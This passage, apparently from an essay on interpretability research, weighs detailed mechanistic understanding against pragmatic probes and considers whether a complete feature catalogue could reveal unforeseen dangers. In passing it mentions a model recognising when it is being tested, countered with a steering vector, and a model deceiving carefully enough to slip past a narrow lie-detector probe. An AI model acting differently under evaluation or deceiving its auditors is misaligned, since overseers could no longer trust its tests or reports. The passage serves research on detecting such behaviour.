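Another argument for the detailed work is scientific. Olah warns that researchers who start from a hypothesis can easily find false support for it. Suppose a layer of an image model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dogs' heads. A linear probe on that layer would still detect dogs' heads very accurately, because those features predict them. The missing detector hardly matters to someone who only wants an alarm, but the probe would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes.

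A detailed theory can also predict when a simple rule will fail. Olah's example is the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Subtracting a steering vector worked on Sonnet 4.5, but without knowing how the model recognises tests, nobody can predict whether it will work on a model that recognises them differently.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will crowd out this kind of understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every interpretability method has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the methods that survive will be the ones that do, whether or not they explain anything. One reader objected in the comments on the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and think some of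 the field should do it, but they believe researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks have improved now that AI agents can run experiments on neurons at large scale.

The strongest practical argument for a complete catalogue is that it could reveal problems nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Every probe has this weakness to some degree, because someone has to choose its examples. Dictionaries and the J-lens can turn up surprises, but only among things that have a latent or a word, and only if somebody notices them. A complete catalogue would include the things they leave out, but it would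 also make surprises harder to notice, since an auditor would have to recognise an unfamiliar danger among perhaps a billion entries.
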